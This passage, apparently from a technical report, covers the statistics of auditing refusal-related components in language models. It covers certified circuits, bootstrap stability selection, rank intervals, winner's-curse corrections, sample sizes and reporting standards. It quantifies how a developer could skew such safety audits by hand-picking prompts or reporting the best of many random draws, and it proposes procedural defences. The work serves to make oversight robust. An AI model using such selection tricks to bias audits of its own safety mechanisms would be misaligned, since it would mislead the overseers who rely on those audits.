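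Scores such as Wanda and SNIP have no upper limit, so this guarantee doesn't apply to them directly. If 128 prompts each give a component a score of 1, replacing one of them with a prompt that scores 100 raises the average to 1.77. An auditor can restore the guarantee by capping each prompt's score, or by using the component's rank on each prompt, scaled from 0 to 1. Either change alters what the average measures, so the auditor should decide on it before seeing the results.

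The limit of k/n assumes the worst possible prompts. An auditor who has kept the score for every prompt can check how fragile a particular result is. Suppose a component leads its nearest rival by an average of 0.02 over 128 prompts, a total lead of 2.56. If it leads by 0.9 on each of three prompts, it would fall behind without them. A reader should know that its place on the list depends on those three prompts.

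In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks chatbots by people's votes. Removing 0.003% of the votes changed which model came first. The leading models were nearly tied, so this could happen without anyone cheating. The researchers used an approximation to find influential votes, then removed those votes and recomputed the ranking exactly, so their method can miss a fragile ranking but won't label a stable one fragile. An auditor comparing two components by their average importance scores doesn't need the approximation. Sorting the calibration examples by the difference between the two components' scores directly identifies the removals that would shift the comparison most.

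### Reporting the best of many draws

Someone could also leave every prompt unchanged, draw many random sets and report only the most favourable, even though each set on its own would be a genuine random sample. If a component's score has a standard deviation of s across prompts, the highest of 1,000 averages over n prompts lies about 3.2 standard errors, or 3.2s/√n, above the true value. With s = 1 and n = 128, that is a shift of 0.29.

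| Draws tried | Shift in standard errors | Shift with 128 prompts | Shift with 2,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 0.43 | 0.11 |

Most of the shift comes from the first few draws. Going from 1,000 draws to a million increases it by only about half, while going from 128 prompts to 2,000 cuts it by three quarters. Larger calibration sets therefore protect against selection as well as ordinary sampling error.

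Scores between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, which halves the figures in the table. Choosing the best of 1,000 draws could still move the average of such scores by 0.14, more than three times the most that replacing five prompts in a single draw could move it.

A search of this kind can reverse only close comparisons. Suppose one component's true score is 0.2 higher than another's, and the difference has a standard deviation of 1 from prompt to prompt. A single draw of 128 prompts ranks them in the wrong order about 1% of the time, so a person who tries 1,000 draws is almost certain to find one that does. If the true difference is 0.4, each draw has about three chances in a million of reversing the order, and 1,000 draws have a 0.3% chance of producing a reversal.

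These figures apply only to random draws. Who chooses the prompts matters mainly because someone who picks them individually can shift the average score much further. If the scores followed a bell curve, the 128 most favourable prompts in a pool of 7,220, the size of the pool Wei and colleagues built, would average about 2.5 standard deviations above the pool's mean. That is more than eight times the shift from the best of 1,000 random draws.

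### Certified Circuits

The k/n limit applies only to bounded scores and simple averages. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, offers a guarantee that works with any method for flagging components. The guarantee limits how much the result can change when someone adds, removes or replaces a few prompts.

The procedure deletes each prompt in a calibration set with probability p_del, then runs the flagging method on the prompts that remain. It does this 1,000 times, each time making a new random deletion from the full set. Each run counts as a vote to include or exclude each component.

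The procedure certifies a component as in if its share of votes for inclusion is above a threshold τ, and as out if the share against is above τ. Otherwise it abstains, and the final circuit excludes the component. Because the shares are estimated from 1,000 runs, a statistical test allows for error, with a correction for testing thousands of components at once. The stated confidence is 99.9%.

The guarantee covers up to r changes to the prompts, where r is the certified radius:

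r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p_del⌋.

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down to a whole number.

Suppose someone replaces r prompts. A run's random deletions remove all r of them with probability p_del^r, leaving the same prompts as if nothing had been replaced. The remaining share of runs, 1 − p_del^r, might all switch their votes. A component that started with more than τ of the votes keeps its majority if that share is at most τ − 0.5. Solving for r gives the formula for the radius.

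A larger radius requires deleting more prompts. With τ = 0.95 and 128 prompts, the trade-off looks like this:

| Deletion probability | Certified radius | Average prompts left per run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 51 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 13 |
| 0.99 | 59 | 1 |

To guard against five changed prompts, the auditor must base every vote on about 13 prompts, and noisy scores will then leave many components without a clear majority. When scores lie between 0 and 1, the k/n limit covers the same five changes without deleting anything. Certification is more useful for scores with no upper limit or for selection rules that don't take an average.

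Anani and colleagues also state that a certified component keeps its status after any change within the radius, but they prove only that the majority stays on the same side. With τ = 0.95 and a deletion probability of 0.6, one replaced prompt could in principle cut a component's share of votes from 96% to 56%. A repeat of the analysis would then abstain on that component, so it would be missing from a second auditor's circuit even though most runs would still include it.

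The guarantee at the largest radii also depends on how the software treats runs that keep no prompts. Anani and colleagues had 100 prompts for each language task, and on two of the three tasks they used a deletion probability of 0.99. Runs would then keep one prompt on average, and 37% would keep none. If these empty runs flagged nothing, no component could get more than 63% of the votes, which is too few for any threshold they used. The software must therefore treat empty runs in some other way. If it redrew them, for example, the same argument with τ = 0.95 would cover 33 changes instead of 59.

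### How the certified circuits performed

Anani and colleagues compared certified circuits with ordinary ones in image models and in GPT-2 small. The table gives some of their results. Size is the share of components the circuit kept at its highest accuracy. The image circuits come from ResNet-101.

| Test | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, certified | Size, ordinary | Size, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
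| ImageNet (photographs) | 83% | 95% | 70% | 34% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that fool classifiers) | 60% | 94% | 40% | 34% |
| IOI | 100% | 100% | 30% | 13% |
| IOI with distracting clauses | 99% | 100% | 80% | 49% |
| IOI-Hard with distracting clauses | 85% | 91% | 30% | 30% |
| Greater-Than | 100% | 100% | 4% | 1% |

IOI-Hard uses longer prompts than IOI. The researchers found every circuit using standard photographs or prompts, so the tests with difficult photographs and distracting clauses measure how well a circuit carries over to a different kind of input.

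The large accuracy gains for images are hard to interpret because of how accuracy is measured. Each circuit is for one class, such as crocodiles, and its accuracy is the share of crocodile pictures that the model labels correctly when only that circuit is active. A circuit that made the model answer "crocodile" to everything would score 100%. On ImageNet-A, the full model labelled only 7% of pictures correctly, compared with 94% for the certified circuits. Circuits that do so much better than the full model can't faithfully describe how it handles those pictures. In a second kind of image model, a vision transformer, accuracy with and without certification differed by only about two percentage points.

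The smaller circuits are better evidence for certification, especially on the language tasks, where they were at least as accurate. For digital watches, the certified neurons responded to watch faces and dials, while many of the neurons the procedure dropped responded to hands and wrists. This fits the idea that unstable components often respond to things that merely appear alongside the subject. An audit of refusal might similarly drop components that respond to a topic common in one set of harmful requests.

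Anani and colleagues tried nine combinations of threshold and deletion probability on each language task and reported the most accurate one. Since each test had only 100 prompts, this selection could account for part of the gain from 85% to 91% on IOI-Hard, but probably not all of it, because the three settings with the largest radii gave almost identical results.

When the researchers searched for circuits again using different collections of images, the certified circuits generally overlapped more with the originals than the ordinary ones did. They also repeated the certification 40 times on the same images with different random deletions, and the circuits overlapped by 0.97 on average. The second result shows that 1,000 votes are enough to settle the outcome for one set of images, but not that a new set would give the same circuit.

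The method is fast enough for routine use when the auditor can save and reuse each input's scores. In the image experiments, 1,000 runs took 2.4 seconds per class, compared with 1.0 second for one run. Small datasets are a bigger obstacle than computing time. With 50 images per class, accuracy fell noticeably at radii of 11 and 59, but with 1,000 images, circuits certified to a radius of 59 did better than ordinary ones on all five image tests.

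The evidence is still limited for safety audits. Anani and colleagues tested no language model larger than GPT-2 small, and none of their tasks involved refusal. They expect the method to extend to larger models but have not shown this.

The guarantee also does not cover a wholly new dataset. To allow for the replacement of all 128 prompts with τ = 0.95, the auditor would need a deletion probability above 0.995, and more than half of the runs would contain no prompts. The guarantee is relative to the starting set, so if someone hand-picked all 128 prompts, the procedure could certify components that are stable only for sets very close to that one. The procedure is better suited to an audit in which the auditor draws most of the prompts and the developer contributes a small, known number.

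### Procedural defences

Rules about who draws the prompts, and when, can prevent selection that would be hard to detect afterwards. Auditors would mostly have to adopt such rules voluntarily. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) notes that the field has no standardised system for auditing its experiments.

Most importantly, the auditor should draw the prompts at random from a pool that matches the claim. The developer can help build the pool. If the prompts come from private records, the developer can give the auditor a numbered index of all the records, and the auditor can choose the numbers. This doesn't protect against a biased pool, so the auditor also needs to know how the developer collected the records and what it left out. If the developer insists on adding particular prompts, the auditor can cap their number and calculate how far they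 could move the scores.

The auditor should also fix the sampling plan before scoring anything. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues for doing this in psychological experiments on language models. Rerunning such an experiment takes seconds and costs pennies, so researchers can easily try many versions and publish one. Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of a test for anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to sway a judgement. Depending on the version, the models seemed to show strong anchoring, none or the reverse.

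Recomputing importance scores takes little compute, so auditors face the same temptation. A plan would specify the pool, the number of prompts, the scoring method and the cut-off. It would also include rules for excluding prompts, such as those the model answers instead of refusing, because an auditor who sets these rules after seeing the scores can influence which components are flagged without adding any prompts. Vaccaro recommends that researchers disclose their pilot tests too. An auditor may have good reasons for trying 15 prompt sets while developing a method, but should report all 15.

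Mahale's study shows that this is practical for circuit analysis. He filed his plan before the main run and kept a dated record of every departure from it. When one of his seven search methods crashed in all 220 attempts, he reported the failure instead of repairing the software.

Publishing the random seed lets anyone redraw the same prompts from the same pool, but it doesn't show that the auditor tried only one seed. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend declaring seeds in advance or combining results over several. An auditor could also take the seed from an event that nobody controls, such as a public lottery draw on a date named in the plan. This would prevent the auditor from picking the best of 1,000 draws, provided that the plan leaves nothing else to adjust.

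Finally, the auditor can hold back a second set of prompts until the list is final. Suppose someone has reported the best of 1,000 draws of 128 prompts, which raised a component's average by about 0.29 when s = 1. If the auditor treats a gap of more than two standard errors as suspicious, they would catch this only about two thirds of the time with a fresh draw of 128 prompts, but almost always with 2,000. The second set should therefore be larger than the first, and the developer should not see it beforehand. The second set loses its value once the auditor has used it to revise the list.

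The auditor should check the behaviour itself on the second set, for instance by counting refusals, instead of repeating the score that helped to choose the list. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of circuits that had the same size and came from the same search method. It measured faithfulness on one set of 100 prompts, by how closely each circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's. On another 100, it measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the model. In 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the search method, the circuit with the better faithfulness score matched the model's answers less often. Some of these reversals come from the change of measure rather than the new prompts, so recomputing faithfulness on a second set wouldn't reveal them.

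## Putting error bars on a ranking

An auditor can estimate how much a list of flagged components would change with other prompts, and report that uncertainty with the list. Most of the tools for this come from statisticians ranking things such as genes, schools and neighbourhoods.

Suppose an auditor studies a model with 1,000 attention heads. The auditor draws 400 harmful requests at random, switches off one head at a time, and measures how far the model's tendency to refuse each request falls. Averaging the 400 scores for each head and flagging the top ten gives these averages:

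1.50, 1.32, 1.10, 0.95, 0.84, 0.78, 0.74, 0.71, 0.69, 0.67.

The eleventh head averages 0.66 and the twelfth 0.64, so the cut-off falls between heads with almost equal scores. Each head's score has a standard deviation of 0.7 across requests, so its average has a standard error of 0.7/√400, or 0.035. If the heads' errors are independent, the difference between two heads' scores has a standard deviation of about 1 across requests, and the difference between their averages has a standard error of 0.05. The auditor keeps the whole table of scores, with a row for each request and a column for each head, because all the methods below use it.

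### How often each head makes the list

To bootstrap the audit, the auditor draws 400 rows from the table with replacement, averages the columns again and flags a new top ten. Repeating this 1,000 times gives each head a selection frequency, which is the share of runs that flagged it. The first six heads would be on nearly every list and the seventh on 98%. The frequencies then fall to about 90% for the eighth head, 76% for the ninth, 57% for the tenth, 46% for the eleventh and 25% for the twelfth. The frequencies of the ten heads originally flagged add up to 9.2, so a rerun keeps 92% of the original list on average.

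Each resampling run has to repeat every step that depends on the prompts, as Méloux and colleagues did when they reran their whole circuit search on each resampled dataset. These steps include dropping requests that the model answers and subtracting a utility list, if the audit does either. The auditor should resample the harmless prompts too, separately if the two sets are independent and in pairs if each harmful request has a harmless partner.

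A selection frequency of 84% doesn't mean that a head has an 84% chance of belonging in the true top ten. Suppose two heads are candidates for the last place and have equal true scores, but their scores in the sample differ by one standard error. The bootstrap adds new noise around that observed difference instead of around zero, so the higher-scoring head is selected in 84% of the runs.

In *Stability Selection*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008) turned selection frequencies into a rule for choosing variables. They draw random halves of the data without replacement, run the selection method on each half, and keep the variables selected in at least a fraction π of the halves. They found that values of π between 0.6 and 0.9 gave similar results, and that 100 half-samples were enough. The averages of half-samples vary around the full sample's average about as much as those of bootstrap samples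 do.

They tested the idea on data about vitamin production in bacteria, with 4,088 genes and only 115 samples. They left six genes intact and shuffled the measurements of all the others, which turned those into noise. A standard selection method clearly separated only three of the six intact genes from the noise. Selection frequencies separated at least four, and all six when they also added randomness to the selection method.

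The rule comes with a limit on mistakes. If each run selects q of p variables on average, the expected number of noise variables that pass the threshold is at most

q² / [(2π − 1) · p].

For ten heads out of 1,000 and a threshold of 0.8, the bound is 100/600, or about 0.17. The auditor would keep eight heads and expect an average of at most one false selection per six such audits.

The proof assumes that the noise variables are interchangeable, so that none is more likely than another to be selected by accident. This is doubtful for attention heads, since some layers are much more sensitive than others. It is also unclear which heads count as noise when nearly every head has some small effect. *Variable selection with error control* (Shah and Samworth, 2011) avoids both problems with a variant that uses complementary pairs of half-samples. The variant limits the number of selected variables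 that the original method would rarely pick, without assuming interchangeability. It therefore limits how many flukes get onto the list, but it does not show that the remaining components cause refusals.

An auditor can also compute selection frequencies over settings instead of prompts. *CIRCUS* (2026) scores a model's edges once, prunes them under many settings, and records how often each edge survives. This is useful because, in Mahale's analyses, the choice of metric changed the conclusion more than the prompts did. But an edge that survives every setting with one set of prompts might disappear with another set.

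An auditor who wants a 95% bootstrap interval for an edge's score should use mean ± 1.96σ, where the mean and standard deviation σ are taken over the edge's scores on τ bootstrap samples. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) instead uses mean ± 1.96σ/√τ to keep only edges whose scores have a consistent sign. Because σ is already the standard error of the edge's score, dividing it by √τ makes the interval too narrow, by a factor of ten with 100 samples. The narrower interval reflects the precision of the bootstrap calculation, which the researcher can improve at will by running more samples. The published formula may still work as a filter.

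### Prompts that belong together

So far the 400 requests have been independent. Suppose instead that the auditor wrote 40 templates and filled each one in ten ways. Requests from one template tend to get similar scores, so ten of them contain less information than ten unrelated requests. If m prompts share each template, and a share ρ of the variance in scores lies between templates, the variance of the average grows by the factor

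1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With m = 10 and ρ = 0.2, the factor is 2.8. The 400 requests are then equivalent to about 143 independent ones, and the standard error of a difference between two heads rises from 0.05 to 0.084.

An ordinary bootstrap would miss this because it draws the 400 rows as if they were unrelated. The auditor should instead draw 40 templates with replacement and take all ten requests from each template drawn. Paraphrases of one request, or several turns from one conversation, should also be drawn as a group. Filling in the same 40 templates more often would help only a little. Even with a thousand versions of each, the standard error would stay at about 0.07.

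When the prompts come from several datasets and the claim extends beyond those datasets, all the prompts in a dataset should be drawn together, for the same reason. This works badly with few datasets, since four allow only 35 different combinations. It is then better to calculate the variance directly, as described below.

Resampling gives no information about prompts the auditor never collected. If all 400 requests are blunt commands, a head that matters only when a request hides its purpose in a story will have a selection frequency near zero, and nothing in the output will show that it was missed.

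### Confidence intervals for ranks

Taking the middle 95% of a head's ranks across bootstrap runs gives an unreliable interval when scores are close together. *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2020) shows that such intervals can contain the true rank less often than they should whenever there are more than two items.

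If 100 heads have true scores so close that chance alone decides which comes first in the sample, the leader's average will lie about 2.5 standard errors above its true value. That head will mostly stay near the top in the bootstrap runs, and the 95% interval for its rank will run from 1 to about 35. But its true rank is about equally likely to be anything from 1 to 100, so the interval will contain it only about 35% of the time.

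Mogstad and colleagues propose comparing scores first and then working out the ranks. They illustrate this with five areas of the United States, ranked by how well children from poor families do as adults. Trenton comes third, with an estimate of 0.433. Linton (0.608) is clearly above it and Albany (0.331) is clearly below, but Gordon (0.443) and Jordan (0.413, with a large standard error) are too close to Trenton to place above or below it. Trenton's rank could therefore be 2, 3 or 4.

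For the attention heads, the auditor computes an interval for the difference between every pair of heads j and k:

(Ŝ_j − Ŝ_k) ± c · se_jk,

where Ŝ is a head's average score and se_jk is the standard error of the difference. If A heads are clearly above head j, meaning that the whole interval lies on one side of zero, and B heads are clearly below it, then j's rank among p heads lies between 1 + A and p − B.

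The constant c has to be large enough that, with 95% probability, every interval contains its true value. For a single pair, c would be 1.96. With 1,000 heads there are 499,500 pairs, and dividing the 5% risk equally among them gives c = 5.3. This choice is safe, but it often makes the intervals wider than necessary because it ignores correlations between the heads.

*Ranking Inferences Based on the Top Choice of Multiway Comparisons* (Fan, Lou and colleagues, 2022) uses a less wasteful method that an auditor can adapt. The auditor subtracts each head's average from its column of scores, multiplies every row by its own random number from a bell curve, and averages the columns. These averages imitate the sampling error, including its correlations between heads. The auditor records the largest difference between any two heads, measured in standard errors, and repeats this many times with new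 random numbers. The 95th percentile of these largest differences is c. If prompts share templates, all the rows from one template should get the same random number.

With c = 5.3 and a standard error of 0.05, two heads differ clearly if their averages are more than 0.27 apart. The audit's tenth-ranked head, at 0.67, has four heads clearly above it. If 24 heads outside the top ten score at least 0.40, the remaining 966 are clearly below the tenth, and its true rank is between 5 and 34.

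These intervals also give a set that should contain the whole true top ten. A head can't be in the top ten if ten others are truly better, so the auditor excludes only heads with at least ten others clearly above them, which leaves 34 heads in this audit. The exclusions are all correct if every interval contains the true difference. Neuhof and Benjamini (2023), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, prove this guarantee for importance scores that are averages over independent examples, the kind most audits use.

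The auditor can also identify the heads that are certain to be in the top ten, which are those with at least 990 others clearly below them. Here only the first four qualify. The audit can therefore report that four heads are in the top ten, that the other six places belong to some of the next 30 heads, and that the remaining 966 are outside it. This is less tidy than a list of ten, but a second auditor with a new sample would be unlikely to contradict it.

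These intervals tend to be too wide. In simulations with 10 to 50 items, Neuhof and Benjamini asked for 90% confidence and got nearly 100%. They suggest first removing items that clearly don't matter, to reduce the number of comparisons. An auditor could do this with a separate batch of prompts, so that the same noise doesn't affect both steps. The guarantee can fail when a few prompts have enormous scores, as may happen with gradient-based methods. Free software exists for the calculation. *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) describes an R package, but the package's guarantees assume many more observations than 400 prompts provide for 1,000 heads.

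Mogstad and colleagues also show the risk of acting on a ranking without error bars. In a Seattle-area experiment, researchers helped low-income families move to neighbourhoods whose estimated mobility was in the top third. The data could not show that these neighbourhoods were better than the rest, so the families may not have moved to places with higher mobility. A developer who freezes ten heads because of their ranks takes a similar risk.

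Rank intervals cover only the error from sampling prompts. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) reports an attention head in GPT-2 that ranked 7th by exact measurement but 27th by a fast approximation, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. With enough prompts, an audit based on the approximation would put a narrow interval around the wrong rank. The auditor can check for this by measuring the exact effects of the 34 remaining heads, which takes far less computation than measuring all 1,000.

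### Why the winners' scores are too high

Heads get flagged partly because they matter and partly because chance raised their scores in the sample, so the scores of flagged heads are too high on average. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it happens even when the prompts are chosen honestly. If 20 heads all have a true score of 0.60, the highest measured score among them will average about 0.665 in a sample of 400 requests.

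The simplest remedy is to score the ten flagged heads again on fresh prompts. Because the auditor chose the heads before collecting the new data, ordinary averages and confidence intervals are valid. The auditor can also split the original sample, choosing heads with one half and estimating their scores with the other, but the choice is then less reliable because it uses only 200 requests.

Corrections that use the same data twice are mainly useful when suitable prompts are scarce, such as when they come from a few real incidents. An obvious one is to widen the intervals until they are right for all 1,000 heads at once. The interval for the top head, which averages 1.50, would grow from 1.43–1.57 to 1.36–1.64.

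Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, point out that most of this widening is unnecessary. A head far below the leader had almost no chance of ranking first by luck, so it contributed very little to the bias. Their "zoom correction" therefore assigns nearly all of the 5% error rate to the leader and the heads scoring close to it. The resulting interval is as wide as the one for all 1,000 heads when every head is tied, and shrinks to the ordinary interval when one head is far ahead.

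In the invented audit, the second head is 0.18 behind the first and the rest are further back. The corrected interval for the top head is about 1.42–1.57, barely wider than the uncorrected one. The correction would be larger near tenth place, where many heads are close together. The method also works for the top k items, and it doesn't require the heads' errors to be independent or to follow a bell curve.

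The zoom correction guarantees that, over many audits, the interval for the top-ranked head will contain that head's true value 95% of the time. The rate may be lower among the audits in which one particular head ranks first. An auditor who writes that head 17 matters for refusal because it ranked first needs a stronger, conditional guarantee that applies to just those audits in which it does.

Conditional intervals can be extremely wide when scores near the cut-off are close. With a strict cut-off, the tenth head made the list only because its average of 0.67 was higher than the eleventh head's 0.66. Once the auditor accounts for that, the tenth head's score adds little information, because any qualifying score had to be above 0.66.

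*Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by making the selection slightly random. Its rule usually picks the sets of items with the highest total scores but sometimes swaps in a close rival. Since a score of 0.65 might also have qualified, the selection reveals less about the scores and leaves more information for estimating them. The user decides how much selection quality to give up, and the method sets the amount of randomness accordingly.

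In a simulated example, this method chose nearly as well as a strict top-k rule and much better than splitting the sample. An older conditional method gave intervals about six times as long as this method's. The zoom correction's intervals were also longer, and they missed the true value too often when Bakshi and colleagues looked at particular winners. The drawback for an audit is that two people with identical data can get different lists. Someone could also rerun the random step until it gives a convenient list, so the auditor would need to fix the seed in advance.

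Fresh prompts are still better when they are easy to get. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (Perry, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared methods that widen an interval around the winner's inflated score with methods that separate selection from estimation. The second kind gave shorter intervals, even compared with the narrowest widened interval that could theoretically work, because an interval centred on a biased estimate has to be wide enough to make up for the bias.

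### How many prompts to collect

If two heads' true scores differ by d = 0.1, with a standard deviation of s = 1 from prompt to prompt, the misranking formula shows that about 270 prompts are needed to reduce the chance of ranking them in the wrong order to 5%.

An audit makes many such comparisons. To keep the chance of any error below 5% over 1,000 comparisons, each one can have an error probability of only 0.005%. The difference must then be 3.89 standard errors instead of 1.645, and the number of prompts becomes

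n = (3.89 · s/d)²,

or about 1,500. Comparing each of the ten flagged heads with each of the other 990 would make 9,900 comparisons and require about 1,950 prompts.

With 1,500 prompts, the two heads will almost certainly appear in the right order, but the auditor may not be able to show that the order is right. The expected difference is exactly at the threshold for a clear result, so the measured difference will fall below it in about half of all samples. The auditor needs about 2,200 prompts to get a clear result 80% of the time.

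| True difference (s = 1) | Right order, one pair | Right order, 1,000 pairs | Clear difference 80% of the time, 1,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 70 | 380 | 560 |
| 0.1 | 270 | 1,500 | 2,200 |
| 0.05 | 1,100 | 6,100 | 9,000 |
| 0.02 | 6,800 | 38,000 | 56,000 |

The number of prompts needed depends much more on the size of the difference than on the number of comparisons. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises it from 1,500 to about 2,800 at d = 0.1, while halving the difference quadruples it. Fan and colleagues found the same pattern for data in which people choose their favourite item from small groups. The data needed to recover the true top K grows with the logarithm of the number of items, but with the inverse square of the gap at the cut-off.

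The auditor can estimate d and s from a pilot sample. In this audit, the tenth and eleventh heads differ by 0.01, and ordering just that pair correctly with 95% probability would take about 27,000 prompts. It is more sensible to treat the two as tied, or to decide beforehand that differences below, say, 0.05 don't matter. These sample sizes assume independent prompts. With ten requests per template and ρ = 0.2, the auditor would need 4,200 requests from 420 templates instead of 1,500 independent requests.

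### Combining several datasets

Suppose the 400 requests came from four datasets with 100 requests each, and the tenth head averaged 0.80, 0.62, 0.71 and 0.55 on them. The overall average is still 0.67, but some of its uncertainty now comes from the choice of datasets. With K datasets and n prompts from each, the variance of the average is

σ_B²/K + σ_W²/(Kn).

σ_W² is the variance between prompts within a dataset, and σ_B² is the variance between the datasets' true averages.

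The four observed averages have a variance of 0.0118. Sampling error alone would produce about 0.7²/100, or 0.0049, which leaves 0.0069 for real differences between datasets. The standard error of the overall average is √(0.0118/4), or 0.054, instead of the 0.035 the auditor would get by ignoring differences between datasets.

More prompts from the same four datasets could not bring the standard error below 0.042. Taking 50 prompts from each of eight datasets would reduce it to about 0.046 without increasing the total number of prompts. Four datasets also give only a rough estimate of the variance between datasets, so a 95% interval must extend 3.2 standard errors each way, from about 0.50 to 0.84. This interval is valid only if the four datasets are a fair sample of the kinds of prompts the claim covers. To compare heads, the auditor should apply the same calculation to the differences in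 their scores.

To test whether two datasets give different lists for reasons other than chance, the auditor can pool their prompts, split them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and compute the overlap between the groups' lists. If the original lists overlap less than the groups' lists do in 95% of 1,000 such splits, the datasets probably differ. Fan, Lou and colleagues (2024) developed more formal tests of whether one item's rank, or the whole top K, differs between two datasets in *Spectral Ranking Inferences based on General Multiway Comparisons*. Their tests are for data on people's choices, so an auditor would have to adapt them to average scores.

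The auditor may also want to combine several lists into one. *SAFEX* draws several subsamples from a pool of harmful requests, lists the most frequently used experts for each, and keeps only the experts that appear on every list. *SAFEX* cites Meinshausen and Bühlmann's stability selection as its inspiration, but stability selection only requires a variable to appear in most runs.

An intersection can only shrink as the auditor adds lists, but a threshold behaves quite differently. The table compares a component that has a 95% chance of appearing on each list, independently, with one that has only a 50% chance:

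| Number of lists | 95% component: on all lists | 95% component: on at least 80% of lists | 50% component: on all lists | 50% component: on at least 80% of lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 98% | 3% | 19% |
| 10 | 60% | 99% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 20 | 36% | 99.7% | under 0.1% | 0.6% |

More lists make it easier to tell reliable components from unreliable ones if the auditor sets a threshold on how often a component must appear. An intersection, which keeps only the components that appear in every list, quickly removes the unreliable ones. But it eventually removes many of the reliable ones too, so the length of the final list depends on how many subsamples the auditor drew.

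Intersecting subsample lists causes another problem when an audit subtracts one final list from another, as *SAFEX* does with its lists for plain and disguised requests. An expert missing from just one of the subsample lists for disguised requests is left off the final list for those requests, and can then count as an expert that controls refusals. Drawing more subsamples makes such accidents more likely.

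*SAFEX* also takes all its subsamples from one pool, so agreement among them shows that an expert's place doesn't depend on which prompts were sampled, but not that it would stay the same with prompts from another source. Pooling selection frequencies across datasets can also hide dependence on the source. A head that appears on every list from three datasets and on none from a fourth has a pooled frequency of 75%, and so does a head that appears on three quarters of the lists from each of the four. More prompts might settle the second head's place, but the first head's place depends on whether the audit's claim covers requests like those in the fourth dataset. The auditor has to compute a selection frequency for each dataset to tell the two heads apart.

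## What an audit report should state

The most specific advice on reporting a list of flagged components probably comes from Méloux and colleagues, who wrote it for circuit researchers. They recommend rerunning the circuit search on at least 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts, then reporting the average overlap between pairs of circuits and how much the circuit's error varies between samples, relative to the average error. They suggest an average overlap above 0.8 as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. Researchers with a lower figure can still publish the circuit, but should warn readers that its structure may be unreliable. They call the threshold tentative and want the field to discuss it.

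They also ask researchers to state and justify every setting, and ideally to show how the circuit changes under other settings. Researchers should disclose when a mechanism appears only under particular settings. Finally, they ask researchers to vary the comparison input, for example over a range of noise levels.

These recommendations cover random sampling and the choice of method, but not who picked the prompts or whether a second source of prompts gives the same list of flagged components.

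CircuitKIT, the software library that Seth and colleagues describe, is broader, with six checks. Two test whether the circuit is sufficient. The other four measure how much it overlaps across fresh samples, how it behaves under other wordings and comparison inputs, how far it outperforms random sets of equal size, and how well it performs on a related task. An optional seventh check repeats the search and measures how much the effect of an intervention varies. Users can run any subset of the checks, so readers learn little from "evaluated with CircuitKIT" unless the report lists which ones were run.

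### What an overlap of 0.8 means

Two lists of equal length with an overlap of 0.8 share 89% of their entries. At that overlap, about seven million of the 65 million weights that Wei and colleagues' method flags at a 1% cut-off would still change with each new calibration sample. Two lists of ten heads have an overlap of 0.82 if they share nine heads and 0.67 if they share eight.

Very few of the circuits that Méloux and colleagues found would pass. Only one of their eight bootstrap averages is above 0.8, and it is for a single-edge circuit. CircuitKIT's lists of whole heads and feed-forward blocks had much higher overlap, so an overlap figure means little unless the report states what kind of component it covers.

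A list can also pass for bad reasons. Long lists overlap by chance, and two random lists that each contained 89% of all components would overlap by 0.8. Few audits flag that many, but CircuitKIT's refusal circuit contains 256 of 364 components, and two random lists of that length would overlap by 0.54. A ranking by weight size alone would score a perfect 1 because it ignores the prompts.

The average can also hide weak entries. In the invented audit of 1,000 heads, the selection frequencies imply that two reruns share about nine of their ten heads, for an overlap of roughly 0.81. The audit would narrowly pass, even though the tenth head appears in only 57% of reruns. Méloux and colleagues similarly acknowledge that their measure treats all edges as equally important, so it could miss a stable core surrounded by minor edges that vary.

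The biggest weakness of the overlap figure is that an auditor can raise it by narrowing the prompts. With 400 short English questions about making weapons, the overlap might be 0.95. Adding fraud, self-harm and requests in Korean would probably lower it, although the resulting list of components would be better evidence about refusal in general.

An audit report should state a second overlap, between lists of flagged components from independent data sources, using the same number of prompts for each list. Li and colleagues' comparison of two sources shows why this second measurement is needed.

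### What to disclose

The table shows what a reader needs to know to judge a list of flagged components. Requirements marked "Inferred" follow from experimental results or statistical reasoning, not from published recommendations.

| Subject | What to state | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The requests, languages and formats that the claim covers | Inferred |
| Choice of prompts | Who chose them, when, and how many other sets they tried | Vaccaro on fixing plans and disclosing pilots; the rest inferred |
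| Contents | Source, number, languages, prompts per harm category, exclusions | Inferred |
| Scoring | Formula, settings, comparison inputs, cut-off | Méloux and colleagues; cut-off inferred |
| Stability within a source | Average overlap, and each component's selection frequency | Méloux and colleagues for overlap; frequencies inferred |
| Stability across sources | Overlap between lists from independent sources | Inferred |
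| Baselines | A list from harmless prompts, and random sets of equal size | Seth and colleagues for random sets; the rest inferred |
| Effect | Change in refusals and in ordinary abilities on fresh prompts | Inferred |

An audit report should give the number of templates as well as the number of prompts, because "400 prompts" is misleading if they come from 40 templates. It should also give the number of prompts the auditor dropped and the reasons for dropping them. CircuitKIT can grade a dataset as green, yellow or red before the search begins, using checks such as whether the model answers correctly often enough and whether any pairs are duplicates. An auditor could include that grade in the report.

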